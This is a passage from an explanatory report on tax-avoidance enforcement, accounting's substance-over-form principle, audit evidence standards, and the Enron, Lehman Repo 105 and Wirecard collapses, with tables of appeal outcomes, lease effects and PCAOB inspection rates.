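Hani and Tebbs found fewer than 15 court decisions applying the 2010 statute through June 2024. The approval rule and the slow pace of tax litigation each account for some of the shortage. The statute covers only transactions after March 30, 2010, and a transaction can take many years to pass through an audit, an internal appeal and a trial. Courts spent much of the following decade applying the older, judge-made doctrine to earlier transactions, so the government was still making the argument.

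Court decisions also leave out every case that settled. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, asked the IRS how many cases had examiners who considered the doctrine, and the IRS could not provide the number. Its record-keeping is a likely reason. The economic substance penalty shares a section of the tax code with other penalties. The large-business division tracks proposed penalties in a field of its case-management system, but managers told TIGTA that the entries might be wrong and that they didn't rely on them.

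The best substitute for a count is a small group of cases in TIGTA's *The IRS Faces Challenges to Address Tax Avoidance Strategies* (2024). An IRS employee had named 23 multinationals that allegedly used a foreign trust structure solely to avoid tax. Examiners had considered the structure in 11 of the audits, but the IRS hadn't specifically addressed its economic substance in any of the 23. In some cases it instead challenged the prices that the companies' subsidiaries charged one another. Managers defended this as another way to address the same avoidance, and said these challenges led to proposed adjustments averaging $219 million, compared with $56 million for other kinds. TIGTA did not judge whether any of the 23 had done anything wrong, so although examiners avoided the economic substance doctrine, the cases don't establish that they let abusive companies go.

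### What happens to penalties on appeal

The economic substance penalty is one of the accuracy-related penalties, which also include penalties for negligence, large understatements of tax and false valuations. TIGTA's *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019) covers these penalties as a group, using 6,709 business returns that the large-business division finished examining in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. Examiners proposed $1.8 billion in accuracy-related penalties on 519 of those returns.

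Taxpayers appealed 308 of those cases to the IRS Office of Appeals, which tries to settle disputes without a trial. By December 2018 it had finished with 195:

| Result of the appeal | Returns | Penalties proposed | Penalties left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Reduced | 30 | $26.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Removed | 153 | $740.5 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **195** | **$772.9 million** | **$8.3 million** |

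The Office of Appeals cut or removed the penalty in 183 cases, eliminating $765 million of the $773 million in penalties. In 92 of the 153 cases where it removed the whole penalty, no additional tax remained on the account, so there was nothing to penalize. This suggests that the examiners' underlying tax claims were weak or were settled generously, more than that the office was lenient about penalties. The other 61 cases are harder to explain that way. Taxpayers did not appeal in another 211 cases, with $357 million in proposed penalties, so the appeals figures don't cover all proposed penalties.

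The audit covers all accuracy penalties and predates the 2022 change, so it doesn't show how often the economic substance penalty is upheld. That penalty might be upheld more often, because a company can't defeat it by pleading good faith. But it would still be dropped if the Office of Appeals conceded the underlying tax. Appeals officers, unlike examiners, are allowed to settle because the government might lose in court.

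Some IRS examiners told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that reversals on appeal discouraged them from proposing penalties. Among audits that produced more than $10,000 in extra tax, the IRS imposed an accuracy penalty in 6 percent of large-business cases and 25 percent of small-business cases. Large companies have better tax departments, which may explain part of the difference.

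### Backdated approvals

Since 1998, the law has required a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, partly to keep examiners from using them as bargaining chips. After the IRS stopped requiring executive approval, the supervisor's signature became the main internal check on the economic substance penalty. The signature is also a report by an interested party, because the government can lose the penalty if the signature is missing or late.

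In *LakePoint Land II v. Commissioner* (2023), the Tax Court found that an IRS supervisor had backdated an approval. The agency's lawyers had given the court a false declaration about the date. The court held that they knew or should have known the declaration was wrong and failed to correct it promptly. The case involved a syndicated conservation easement, in which investors buy into land, give up the right to develop it and deduct the supposed value of that right as a charitable gift.

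The IRS then reviewed 1,268 cases of the same type and found 13 without valid approval, according to TIGTA's *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026). Seven had backdated approvals, and the IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties in those seven cases. In the other six, staff had added an alternative penalty after the supervisor signed. IRS lawyers found some of the altered forms by checking the files' electronic properties, which showed edits after the digital signature. TIGTA could not confirm that approval had come in time in six more files because documents were missing.

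Backdating was rare, occurring in seven of 1,268 cases (about half of one percent), and the penalties mostly concerned inflated valuations rather than economic substance. But the IRS had no policy against backdating, and the harshest discipline was a written reprimand. The agency also missed the problem until a taxpayer challenged a date in court, so an enforcer's own records evidently need checking too.

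### The British alternative

Britain has a more open system. Under its general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, the tax authority must normally consult an independent advisory panel before it can cancel a tax advantage. The panel considers whether the taxpayer's arrangement was a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax rules. Its opinions aren't binding, but courts must take them into account, and the government publishes them without the taxpayers' names. In the first opinion, from 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion, and most later opinions have also gone against the taxpayer. The tax authority chooses which cases to send, so this record has the same selection problem as the American one. But anyone can count the opinions and read the reasons, which is impossible for penalties that the IRS proposes and then drops in private.

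### Can an unused rule deter?

Hani and Tebbs allow that the 2010 law may have scared people into complying, which would help explain why so few cases reached the courts. Some early reactions fit this. Within hours of the law's passage, Skadden told clients to "proceed cautiously". ICIJ found in leaked documents that the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte added contract terms saying they wouldn't pay if a client incurred the penalty. These terms shifted the risk to clients, but they don't necessarily mean the firms told clients to abandon their plans.

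After the 2011 directive, Jasper Cummings, a co-author of the lobbying letter, wrote that the doctrine would now resemble Santa Claus, "more talked about than seen". Another contributor wrote in 2018 that it had arguably lost any deterrent effect, because taxpayers knew that the IRS was unlikely to raise it. Liberty Global carried out Project Soy that year, with help from Deloitte. When the IRS relaxed its procedure in 2022, advisers began warning their clients again.

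The statute and its penalty stayed the same in those years, but the chance that an examiner would apply them changed. Advisers seem to have responded more to that chance than to the law, which counts against the idea that the doctrine deters without enforcement. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists mostly of what advisers wrote, and nobody has counted the transactions that companies considered and then dropped. Some companies may have stayed cautious because the IRS could change its procedure at any time, and a company that had relied on the 2011 directive could still face an audit under the looser rules of 2022.

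## How accountants report substance and auditors check it

A tax court looks past the form of a transaction only after someone challenges it. In financial reporting, the company itself must do this whenever it prepares its accounts, and an outside auditor then checks them. The incentives also differ, because a company usually wants investors to see high profits and low debts.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets accounting standards for much of the world, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets them for the United States. Each has a conceptual framework, which describes the general aims behind its detailed standards. The international framework of 1989 listed substance over form by name. The two boards dropped the phrase when they rewrote their frameworks together, because they thought a broader requirement, faithful representation, already covered it.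 FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) explains that a report of a legal form that differs from the economic substance could not be faithful, so a separate rule would be "redundant". The IASB has since put the point back into its framework's main text. The Australian edition, AASB's *Chapter 2—Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, states that information about legal form alone is not a faithful representation if the substance is different.

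A perfectly faithful representation would be complete, neutral and free from error. An estimate can be free from error without being exact. Nobody can prove that an estimate of a building's value is correct, but it can still be faithful if the company labels it as an estimate, explains its limits and applies a suitable method properly. Both boards also require information to be relevant, because a faithful figure can be useless. A company that received a factory through a government grant could truthfully report that the factory cost nothing, but investors would learn very little from that.

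The American framework doesn't bind companies directly. The Journal of Accountancy describes FASB's concepts statements as "nonauthoritative", meaning that the board uses them as tools for writing standards. Companies follow the standards, so the aim of faithful representation affects their reports mainly through those standards.

### Leases

A company that needs a machine can buy one with a loan or lease one. The loan appears on the company's balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. Until 2019, most leases did not, because someone else owned the machine and the company was only paying rent.

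The old rules took some account of substance. Under IAS 17, the previous international standard, a company had to report a lease as a debt if it was economically similar to buying the asset. The company disclosed all other leases, known as operating leases, only in the notes to its accounts. The American rules used numerical thresholds. For example, a lease went on the balance sheet if it covered at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

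Suppose a company has $2,000,000 in assets, $1,000,000 in liabilities and therefore $1,000,000 in equity, the owners' share. It needs a machine that costs $1,000,000 and will last ten years. A leasing firm offers the machine for seven years at $150,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, with no right to cancel. At 6 percent interest, the present value of the payments is:

$150,000 × (1 − 1.06⁻⁷) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $837,000

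The lease covers 70 percent of the machine's life, and its present value is about 84 percent of the machine's price, so it stays below both thresholds.

| | Assets | Liabilities | Equity | Liabilities ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| Lease under the old rules | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| Lease under IFRS 16 | $2,837,000 | $1,837,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.84 |
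| Loan of $1,000,000 to buy the machine | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 2.00 |

Under the old rules, signing the lease doesn't change the company's balance sheet, although the company now owes seven payments that it can't avoid. IFRS 16, which replaced IAS 17 in 2019, requires the company to report the present value of those payments as a liability and its right to use the machine as an asset.

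The yearly expense changes too. Under the old rules, the company reported a level rent expense of $150,000 a year. Under IFRS 16, it instead reports depreciation and interest, totaling about $170,000 in the first year and $128,000 in the last. The total over seven years is $1,050,000 either way. FASB also moved leases onto the balance sheet but typically keeps the level expense for leases of this kind.

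According to the IASB (2016), listed companies had about $3.3 trillion in lease commitments, more than 85 percent of which was not on their balance sheets. Investors made their own estimates of this missing debt from the notes to the accounts, but they often guessed too high, so some companies may have looked more indebted than they were.

Better information under IFRS 16 has cost companies more than the IASB expected. The board's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016) predicted that companies' costs would be only marginally higher than before once they had updated their systems. According to Forvis Mazars' *Post-implementation review of IFRS 16*, the board had observed by March 2026 that ongoing costs were higher than anticipated and was looking for ways to reduce them. Most respondents to EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, still thought the standard was broadly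 working. The IASB (2026) planned to publish the results of its review in the last quarter of the year.

### Controlled entities

A company can also keep a debt off its balance sheet by having a separate entity borrow the money. Suppose a retailer arranges for a new entity to borrow $50 million and build a warehouse. A charitable trust owns all the entity's shares, but under the contracts the retailer makes every important decision about the warehouse, keeps any profit from its sale and covers any loss.

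Legally, the debt belongs to an entity in which the retailer owns nothing. IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, requires a company to combine another entity's accounts with its own if it controls that entity. Control has three elements:

- power over the activities that most affect the entity's returns
- exposure, or rights, to returns that vary with the entity's performance
- the ability to use that power to affect those returns

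The retailer meets all three without owning a share, so the $50 million goes on its balance sheet. American rules would probably lead to the same result. They start with voting rights but have a separate test for entities in which votes don't show who is in charge. That test also depends on power and on exposure to gains and losses.

### Breaking a report into assertions

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002.

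Auditors can't test a claim as broad as "these accounts are fair", so they divide it into narrower claims called assertions. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, groups them into five categories. The table applies these categories to a company that reports that a customer owes it $400,000.

| Assertion | What management claims | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The sale took place and the customer owes the money | Ask the customer |
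| Completeness | The accounts include every such debt | Trace shipping documents to the sales records |
| Valuation or allocation | $400,000 is the right amount | See how much the customer paid after the year ended |
| Rights and obligations | The company still has the right to the money | Check whether it has sold the debt to a bank |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify and describe the debt properly | Check that it isn't really a loan to a director |

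Evidence that supports one assertion may not support another. If every customer on the company's list confirms its debt, the auditor has good evidence that those debts exist, but none about debts that the company left off the list. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the shipping documents, and check whether each delivery appears in the accounts. PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* gives a stock exchange price as an example of relevant evidence for the value of a company's shares in another business, but the price wouldn't show that the company owns them.

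### Ranking the evidence

Auditors also have to judge how far they can trust each piece of evidence. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives through someone else, and original documents are better than copies. The company's own records deserve more trust if it has effective controls over them. Put together, these principles give a rough order, from strongest to weakest:

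1. Evidence that the auditor gets directly, such as a bank's reply to the auditor's own letter
2. Outside documents that the company passes on, such as a bank statement from its files
3. The company's own records
4. What managers say

This order has exceptions. If a customer confirms a balance without checking it, or is a friend of the chief executive, well-controlled records could be better evidence. Under the standard, the quantity of evidence can't make up for its poor quality. For example, hearing the same explanation from five managers adds little to hearing it from one.

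Outside documents that reach auditors through the company have become a particular concern because a company can edit an electronic bank statement before handing it over. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes.

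At the end of an audit, auditors must get a letter from senior managers confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the financial records and have no undisclosed side agreements. PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* says these letters are evidence but "not a substitute for the application of those auditing procedures" that an opinion needs. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion. If other evidence contradicts something in the letter, the auditor has to investigate and consider whether to trust the rest of it.

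The letter is most useful when better evidence doesn't exist. If a company plans to close a division, there may be few documents that prove the intention, so a signed statement adds some evidence. Managers' answers to questions also have limits as evidence, and under AS 1105 they are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion about an important assertion. But PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who responded to a risk of fraud only by asking questions, according to *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

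### Confirmations

A confirmation is a written reply that an outsider sends directly to the auditor. The PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It replaced a standard from 1991, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*.

The old standard required auditors to confirm what customers owed, but not cash held at a bank. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said this made no sense, as reported in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation*. Most auditors were already confirming cash. Under the new standard, they must do so or look directly at the outside party's own information, for example through read-only access to the bank's system. If experience suggests that customers won't respond, the auditor can use indirect evidence for customer debts, such as later payments, but the standard has no matching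 exception for cash.

AS 2310 requires the auditor to choose the items, send the confirmation requests and receive the replies, so that the company has no chance to intercept or alter them. A reply from an unexpected email address is a warning sign. An oral reply counts as no reply, so the auditor must look for other evidence.

The wording of the request also affects how useful the reply is as evidence. An auditor can ask a customer to confirm that it owes $400,000, or leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. The blank form may give better evidence because the customer has to look up the figure, but fewer customers may answer. Some auditors use negative requests, which ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees. A missing reply could then mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter. Auditors can no longer rely on negative requests alone.

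An auditor can confirm a balance and still miss the substance of the deal. A customer might truthfully confirm a $400,000 purchase while holding a side letter that lets it return all the goods next month. For risky or unusual transactions, auditors should consider also asking the other party to confirm the terms, including any side agreements.

### Sampling and materiality

A large company records too many transactions for an auditor to check each one, so auditors usually test a sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds that the company overstated them by $3,000 in total. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the auditor can project an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000.

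A sample can also miss a problem completely. If 20 of the 1,000 items are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 35 percent chance of containing none of them. If only five are false, the chance rises to about 77 percent. Auditors reduce this risk by examining very large or suspicious items individually, but they can't project those results to the rest because they didn't choose the items to be representative.

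The auditor then has to decide whether an error is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors to express this threshold as a dollar amount when they plan the audit. They then set a lower limit for each account, known as tolerable misstatement, because several small errors can add up to a material one. If the limit for the account in the sampling example were $50,000, the projected $60,000 would exceed it, and the auditor would have to do more work or ask for a correction.

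A small payment to a director's relative could matter more to investors than a larger mistake in the office supplies account, so auditors may need a lower materiality threshold for such transactions. But the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors usually can't design tests to find errors that are material only because of their nature. An audit gives "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute.

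### Independence

An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may accept weak evidence or set the threshold for a "material" error too high. PCAOB standards therefore require auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. Even an impartial auditor fails the second requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. Auditors must also practice professional skepticism, which means assuming neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

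Auditors are less independent because the companies they audit pay them. A committee of the company's directors, rather than its managers, hires and oversees the audit firm, which should help, but the firm still has a financial reason to keep the client.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

The old lease thresholds show why accountants disagree about how precise a standard should be. With a 90 percent threshold, a company knows in advance how to report a lease, and any auditor can check the calculation. But the company can also negotiate a lease at 89 percent and keep the debt off its balance sheet, even though the lease is almost the same as one at 91 percent. According to Grant Thornton's *Major reforms to global lease accounting* (2016), the IASB had long believed that the division between the two types of lease encouraged companies to structure leases this way.

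Detailed rules also tend to accumulate, which gives someone looking for a gap plenty of places to look. Entities like the retailer's warehouse company are called special purpose entities, and Enron made them notorious. A sample management letter in the PCAOB's standards lists seven pronouncements that might govern a company's dealings with them.

A broad principle is harder to get around than a specific rule, but also harder to apply. Suppose the trust that owns the warehouse entity formally makes every decision but always follows the retailer's advice. Two honest accountants could disagree about whether the retailer has power over the entity. The retailer will prefer the answer that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, and an auditor who objects can't point to a number, only to a judgment that differs from a paying client's. A regulator who challenges the accounts later has to show that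 the retailer's judgment was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it broke a rule. FASB concedes that it has found no way to measure how faithful a report is.

FASB defends individual judgment on materiality, arguing that a general threshold replaces the judgment of people who know the company's circumstances with a collective judgment that isn't always better. This is a good argument if the person making the judgment is experienced and reasonable, as FASB assumes, but a weaker one if that person's bonus depends on the answer.

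The main problem with the lease rules, however, may have been their all-or-nothing result rather than the precision of the American version. IAS 17 used general descriptions where the American rules had percentages, and companies still structured leases to keep them off the balance sheet. Under both standards, a small change in the contract could remove an entire debt. The IASB fixed this by abolishing the distinction for nearly all leases, so companies had much less to gain from structuring them. Leases of 12 months or less can still stay off the balance sheet, as can leases of low-value items such as personal computers. Service contracts also stay off, so a company may still try to present a lease as a service. Telling the two apart again takes judgment, because it depends on whether the customer controls the use of a particular asset.

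The new confirmation standard combines the principles-based and rules-based approaches. The PCAOB calls its requirements "more principles-based" because they cover any method of communication, including ones that didn't exist in 1991. Yet the requirement to get outside evidence for cash is close to a fixed rule. This division seems sensible, since technology changes quickly without changing the reason for asking the bank.

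Accountants also have less freedom than judges to override a rule that produces a misleading result. The court in *Gregory* could reject a transaction that met every word of the statute. International standards let a company depart from a requirement that would make its accounts misleading, but only in extremely rare circumstances. More often, the standard-setters have to rewrite the rule. In 2005 the SEC estimated that American public companies had about $1.25 trillion in leases off their balance sheets. Companies could keep reporting operating leases only in the notes until IFRS 16 took effect in 2019.

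## Enron, Lehman and Wirecard: the accounting rule in practice

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020. Auditors had approved all three companies' accounts, even though the accounts did not come close to representing their finances faithfully. Enron and Lehman mostly reported real transactions in ways that hid their economic effect. Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in cash that did not exist.

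### Enron's 3 percent

Enron did much of its business through special purpose entities. Under the American rules of the 1990s, a company could leave such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3 percent of its capital and kept that money at risk. The SEC's staff treated 3 percent as a minimum and expected some entities to need more, according to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which three of Enron's directors wrote after the scandal broke.

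In 1997 Enron shared control of an investment partnership called JEDI with a California pension fund, so JEDI's debts stayed off Enron's books. Enron wanted to buy out the fund for $383 million but needed a new partner to keep the debts off. It couldn't find an outside investor, so it helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the fund's share. Chewco's money came from three sources:

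- a $240 million loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million in "equity"

The equity was 3 percent of the total, the minimum required. But only about $125,000 of it came from Kopper, and Barclays lent the rest. The documents let the bank describe its money as a loan while Enron described it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. Barclays could recover that much from the deposit, so that part of its money wasn't at risk. Even if the bank's loans counted as equity, Chewco had at most $4.9 million of equity at risk, or 1.3 percent of the total.

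Chewco therefore broke the rule as written, but the rule required little. If a truly independent investor had controlled Chewco and put another $6.6 million at risk, Enron might have been allowed to leave out the $711 million of debt that it later added to its 1997 accounts.

Enron used entities called the Raptors to hide losses. It owned shares in risky companies and wanted to record a hedge, a contract under which someone else covers the loss if an investment falls. A real hedge needs an outsider who can afford to pay, but Enron funded the Raptors mainly with its own stock. If an investment fell by $60 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $60 million, and Enron would record a gain that canceled the loss. But the Raptor could pay only with the stock Enron had given it, so Enron still bore the loss. The outside equity came from a partnership managed by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow.

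Raptor transactions produced $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. These hedges failed when Enron's stock and its investments fell together. Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron had accounted for the transactions improperly, although its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounting. Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, so it was partly checking its own work.

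Enron had disclosed its dealings with Fastow's partnerships, but in language too obscure for investors to understand them. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, and newspapers reported on Fastow's role that October. Enron and Andersen did not look closely at Chewco until then, almost four years after the deal. Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had misjudged a smaller entity but that Enron had apparently withheld critical information about Chewco, according to Hart Energy's *Enron's SPEs, Andersen, SEC and FASB*.

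Fastow pleaded guilty and received six years in prison. In 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive. Lay died before sentencing, and a judge later reduced Skilling's sentence from 24 years to 14. A jury had convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, not for its audits. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict in 2005. By then the firm had long stopped auditing public companies.

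FASB replaced the 3 percent test in 2003. Under the new rule, the company that would bear most of an entity's expected losses or receive most of its gains had to report the entity's debts. FASB also presumed that equity below 10 percent was too little unless the company could show otherwise. Some banks responded by selling just enough of the expected losses to an outsider. In 2009 FASB replaced the expected-loss calculation with today's broader test of power and economic exposure.

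### Lehman's Repo 105

Banks often borrow cash for a few days through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank transfers securities to a lender for cash, and agrees to repay the cash later with interest and take the securities back. This is a loan with collateral, and banks normally report it as one.

Lehman reported most of its repos as borrowing, but it reported a variant that it called Repo 105 as a sale. In a Repo 105 deal, it gave the lender at least $105 in securities for every $100 in cash, compared with about $102 in an ordinary repo. Under the accounting standard, whether a deal counted as a sale depended partly on whether the borrower would have enough cash to buy replacements if the lender failed to return the securities. Lehman reasoned that $100 in cash wouldn't buy $105 in securities, so it had given up control of them. It could not find an American law firm to support this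 treatment, so it relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and ran the deals through its London subsidiary.

The effect on Lehman's accounts depended on timing:

1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman transferred the securities and recorded a sale. Cash replaced the securities on its balance sheet.
2. It used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced both its assets and its liabilities.
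3. It reported its balance sheet as of the last day of the quarter.
4. A few days later it borrowed again, repaid the cash with interest and took the securities back.

A bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate Lehman's failure. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) calculated the effect on net leverage, the ratio Lehman promoted to investors. Net leverage is net assets (total assets minus items such as collateral held for loans to others) divided by tangible equity. A higher ratio means a smaller fall in asset values would wipe out the owners' stake. The table gives the figures for May 31, 2008.

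| | As Lehman reported | With Repo 105 treated as borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets | $327,774 million | $378,157 million |
| Tangible equity | $27,179 million | $27,179 million |
| **Net leverage** | **12.1** | **13.9** |

The second column adds back the $50,383 million in securities that Lehman had temporarily removed. The difference of 1.8 points is large by Lehman's own standard, since the bank considered a change of 0.1 enough to reopen a closed balance sheet. Lehman was still reducing its leverage, but from a higher level than investors knew. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 points between November 2007 and May 2008, and it would have fallen by 3.9 with the borrowing included.

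Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and Lehman could usually have borrowed from the same lenders against the same securities. Witnesses agreed that the main aim was to shrink the reported balance sheet. Just before one quarter ended, an executive asked a colleague to remove another $2 billion and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Martin Kelly, Lehman's financial controller, told Valukas that "there was no substance to the transactions". Tax courts look for something similar when they ask whether a deal had any purpose apart from tax.

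Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had complied with the accounting standard. He argued that even if it had, investors needed to know that it would have to buy back some $50 billion in securities within days. Lehman never told them, and it stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repurchase agreements as financings, so its report contained a false statement as well as a misleading ratio.

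Lehman started using Repo 105 in about 2001. Its directors, its regulators and the rating agencies told Valukas that they hadn't known about it. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), knew about the accounting policy, and a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, raised the deals with EY in June 2008. The public found out in March 2010, 18 months after the bankruptcy.

Valukas found enough evidence to support civil claims against EY, Lehman's chief executive and three of its former finance chiefs. But the SEC never charged the bank, its executives or EY over Repo 105. New York's attorney general sued EY for fraud in December 2010, and the firm settled in 2015 for $10 million, with no finding of wrongdoing. EY separately paid investors $99 million, while other defendants, including banks and Lehman's officers and directors, paid them more than $500 million. According to Knowledge at Wharton, EY denied doing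 anything wrong and blamed market conditions for Lehman's problems.

In 2011 FASB removed the question about replacement cash from its test, so companies could no longer use extra collateral to report this kind of borrowing as a sale. In 2014 it also required companies to disclose more about similar deals that they still reported as sales.

### Following the rules as a defense

Valukas's view that technical compliance was not enough had a precedent in *United States v. Simon*, a criminal case against three auditors who had certified the 1962 accounts of Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Continental had lent about $3.5 million to its affiliate Valley, which lent roughly the same amount to Harold Roth, Continental's president. Roth had used the two companies to finance his stock market trades and could not repay the money.

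The auditors knew this before they certified the accounts. About 80 percent of the collateral they accepted from Roth and his family was stock and convertible debt issued by Continental itself, which was likely to lose its value just when Continental needed it. A note to the accounts stated that the collateral was worth more than the net amount Valley owed, but did not mention Roth's borrowing or describe the collateral. The note also subtracted about $1 million that Continental owed Valley from Valley's debt, although the two debts couldn't be offset. Valley actually owed $3.9 million. The auditors had valued the collateral at just under $3 million, and ten days later it was worth $395,000.

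Eight prominent accountants testified that, apart from the subtraction, the note complied with accepted accounting principles. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict them only if the accounts departed from those principles. He refused and told the jury to ask whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position. He described compliance as evidence that "may be very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive". The jury convicted all three defendants, and the judge fined them between $5,000 and $7,000 each.

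Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Carl J. Simon*, Friendly (1969) upheld the convictions. He accepted that auditors don't ordinarily have to find out what an affiliate does with a loan. But once they know that the company's president is looting it, he reasoned, they can't leave that out just because accounting principles don't specifically require them to mention it.

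The decision leaves some room for a defense based on compliance. The expert witnesses had relied on their general judgment about what to disclose and, as Friendly noted, couldn't point to a specific rule. Lehman could cite a detailed standard for recording a sale, so *Simon* is weaker authority against Lehman's accounting entries than against its silence about the buybacks. Prosecutors also had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were false, which is much harder than proving that the accounts misled investors.

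### Wirecard's missing cash

Repo 105 resembles a gamed pass, because Lehman could at least argue that it had satisfied the accounting test. Wirecard's cash is closer to a false success. The company reported €1.9 billion in accounts in Asia, but the money was not there, and establishing that did not require an accountant to interpret a contract or decide who controlled an entity.

EY, which also audited Wirecard, did not check the balances properly. Fortune (2020), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY's auditors relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee to verify money at a Singapore bank. Auditors consider such evidence less reliable than a reply directly from the bank. Asking the bank directly could have exposed the missing money years earlier.

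Sending a confirmation request is not enough if the company being audited controls where it goes. In an earlier fraud, Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, gave its auditors a confirmation address that belonged to one of its lawyers, according to Fortune.

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015 and published detailed fraud allegations, based partly on a whistleblower's documents, in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against Wirecard's stock and filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. Wirecard then hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to answer the allegations. According to UBC Wiki, KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm at least €1 billion in cash, and on June 16 two Philippine banks told EY that documents supposedly confirming the €1.9 billion were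 fraudulent. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did "not exist" (Chanjaroen, 2020, *That missing $2.1 billion in Wirecard's accounts*). The admission came more than five years after the press first questioned the accounts and about 17 months after the detailed allegations.

In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for its audits of Wirecard's 2016 to 2018 accounts and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients such as listed companies, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. It also fined five current and former employees between €23,000 and €300,000 each, according to Global Relay's *EY banned and fined by German regulator over Wirecard work*. The regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY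 over Wirecard work* (2023).

The criminal case has taken longer. By June 2026, Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, had spent more than five years in pre-trial custody, according to Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026), which puts the damage from the collapse at about €24 billion. Braun says another executive, Jan Marsalek, deceived him. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September the judges called his claim to be a victim baseless. They plan to rule on Braun and two co-defendants on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Marsalek is still a fugitive, and some 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

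### How often audits fall short

Famous collapses are a poor guide to ordinary audits. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many had serious deficiencies. A serious deficiency, listed in Part I.A of its reports, means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been right.

The table gives the combined rate for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The data comes from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

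| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 the rates ranged from 5 percent at Deloitte and EY to 13 percent at KPMG. Two smaller firms did much worse, with 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton.

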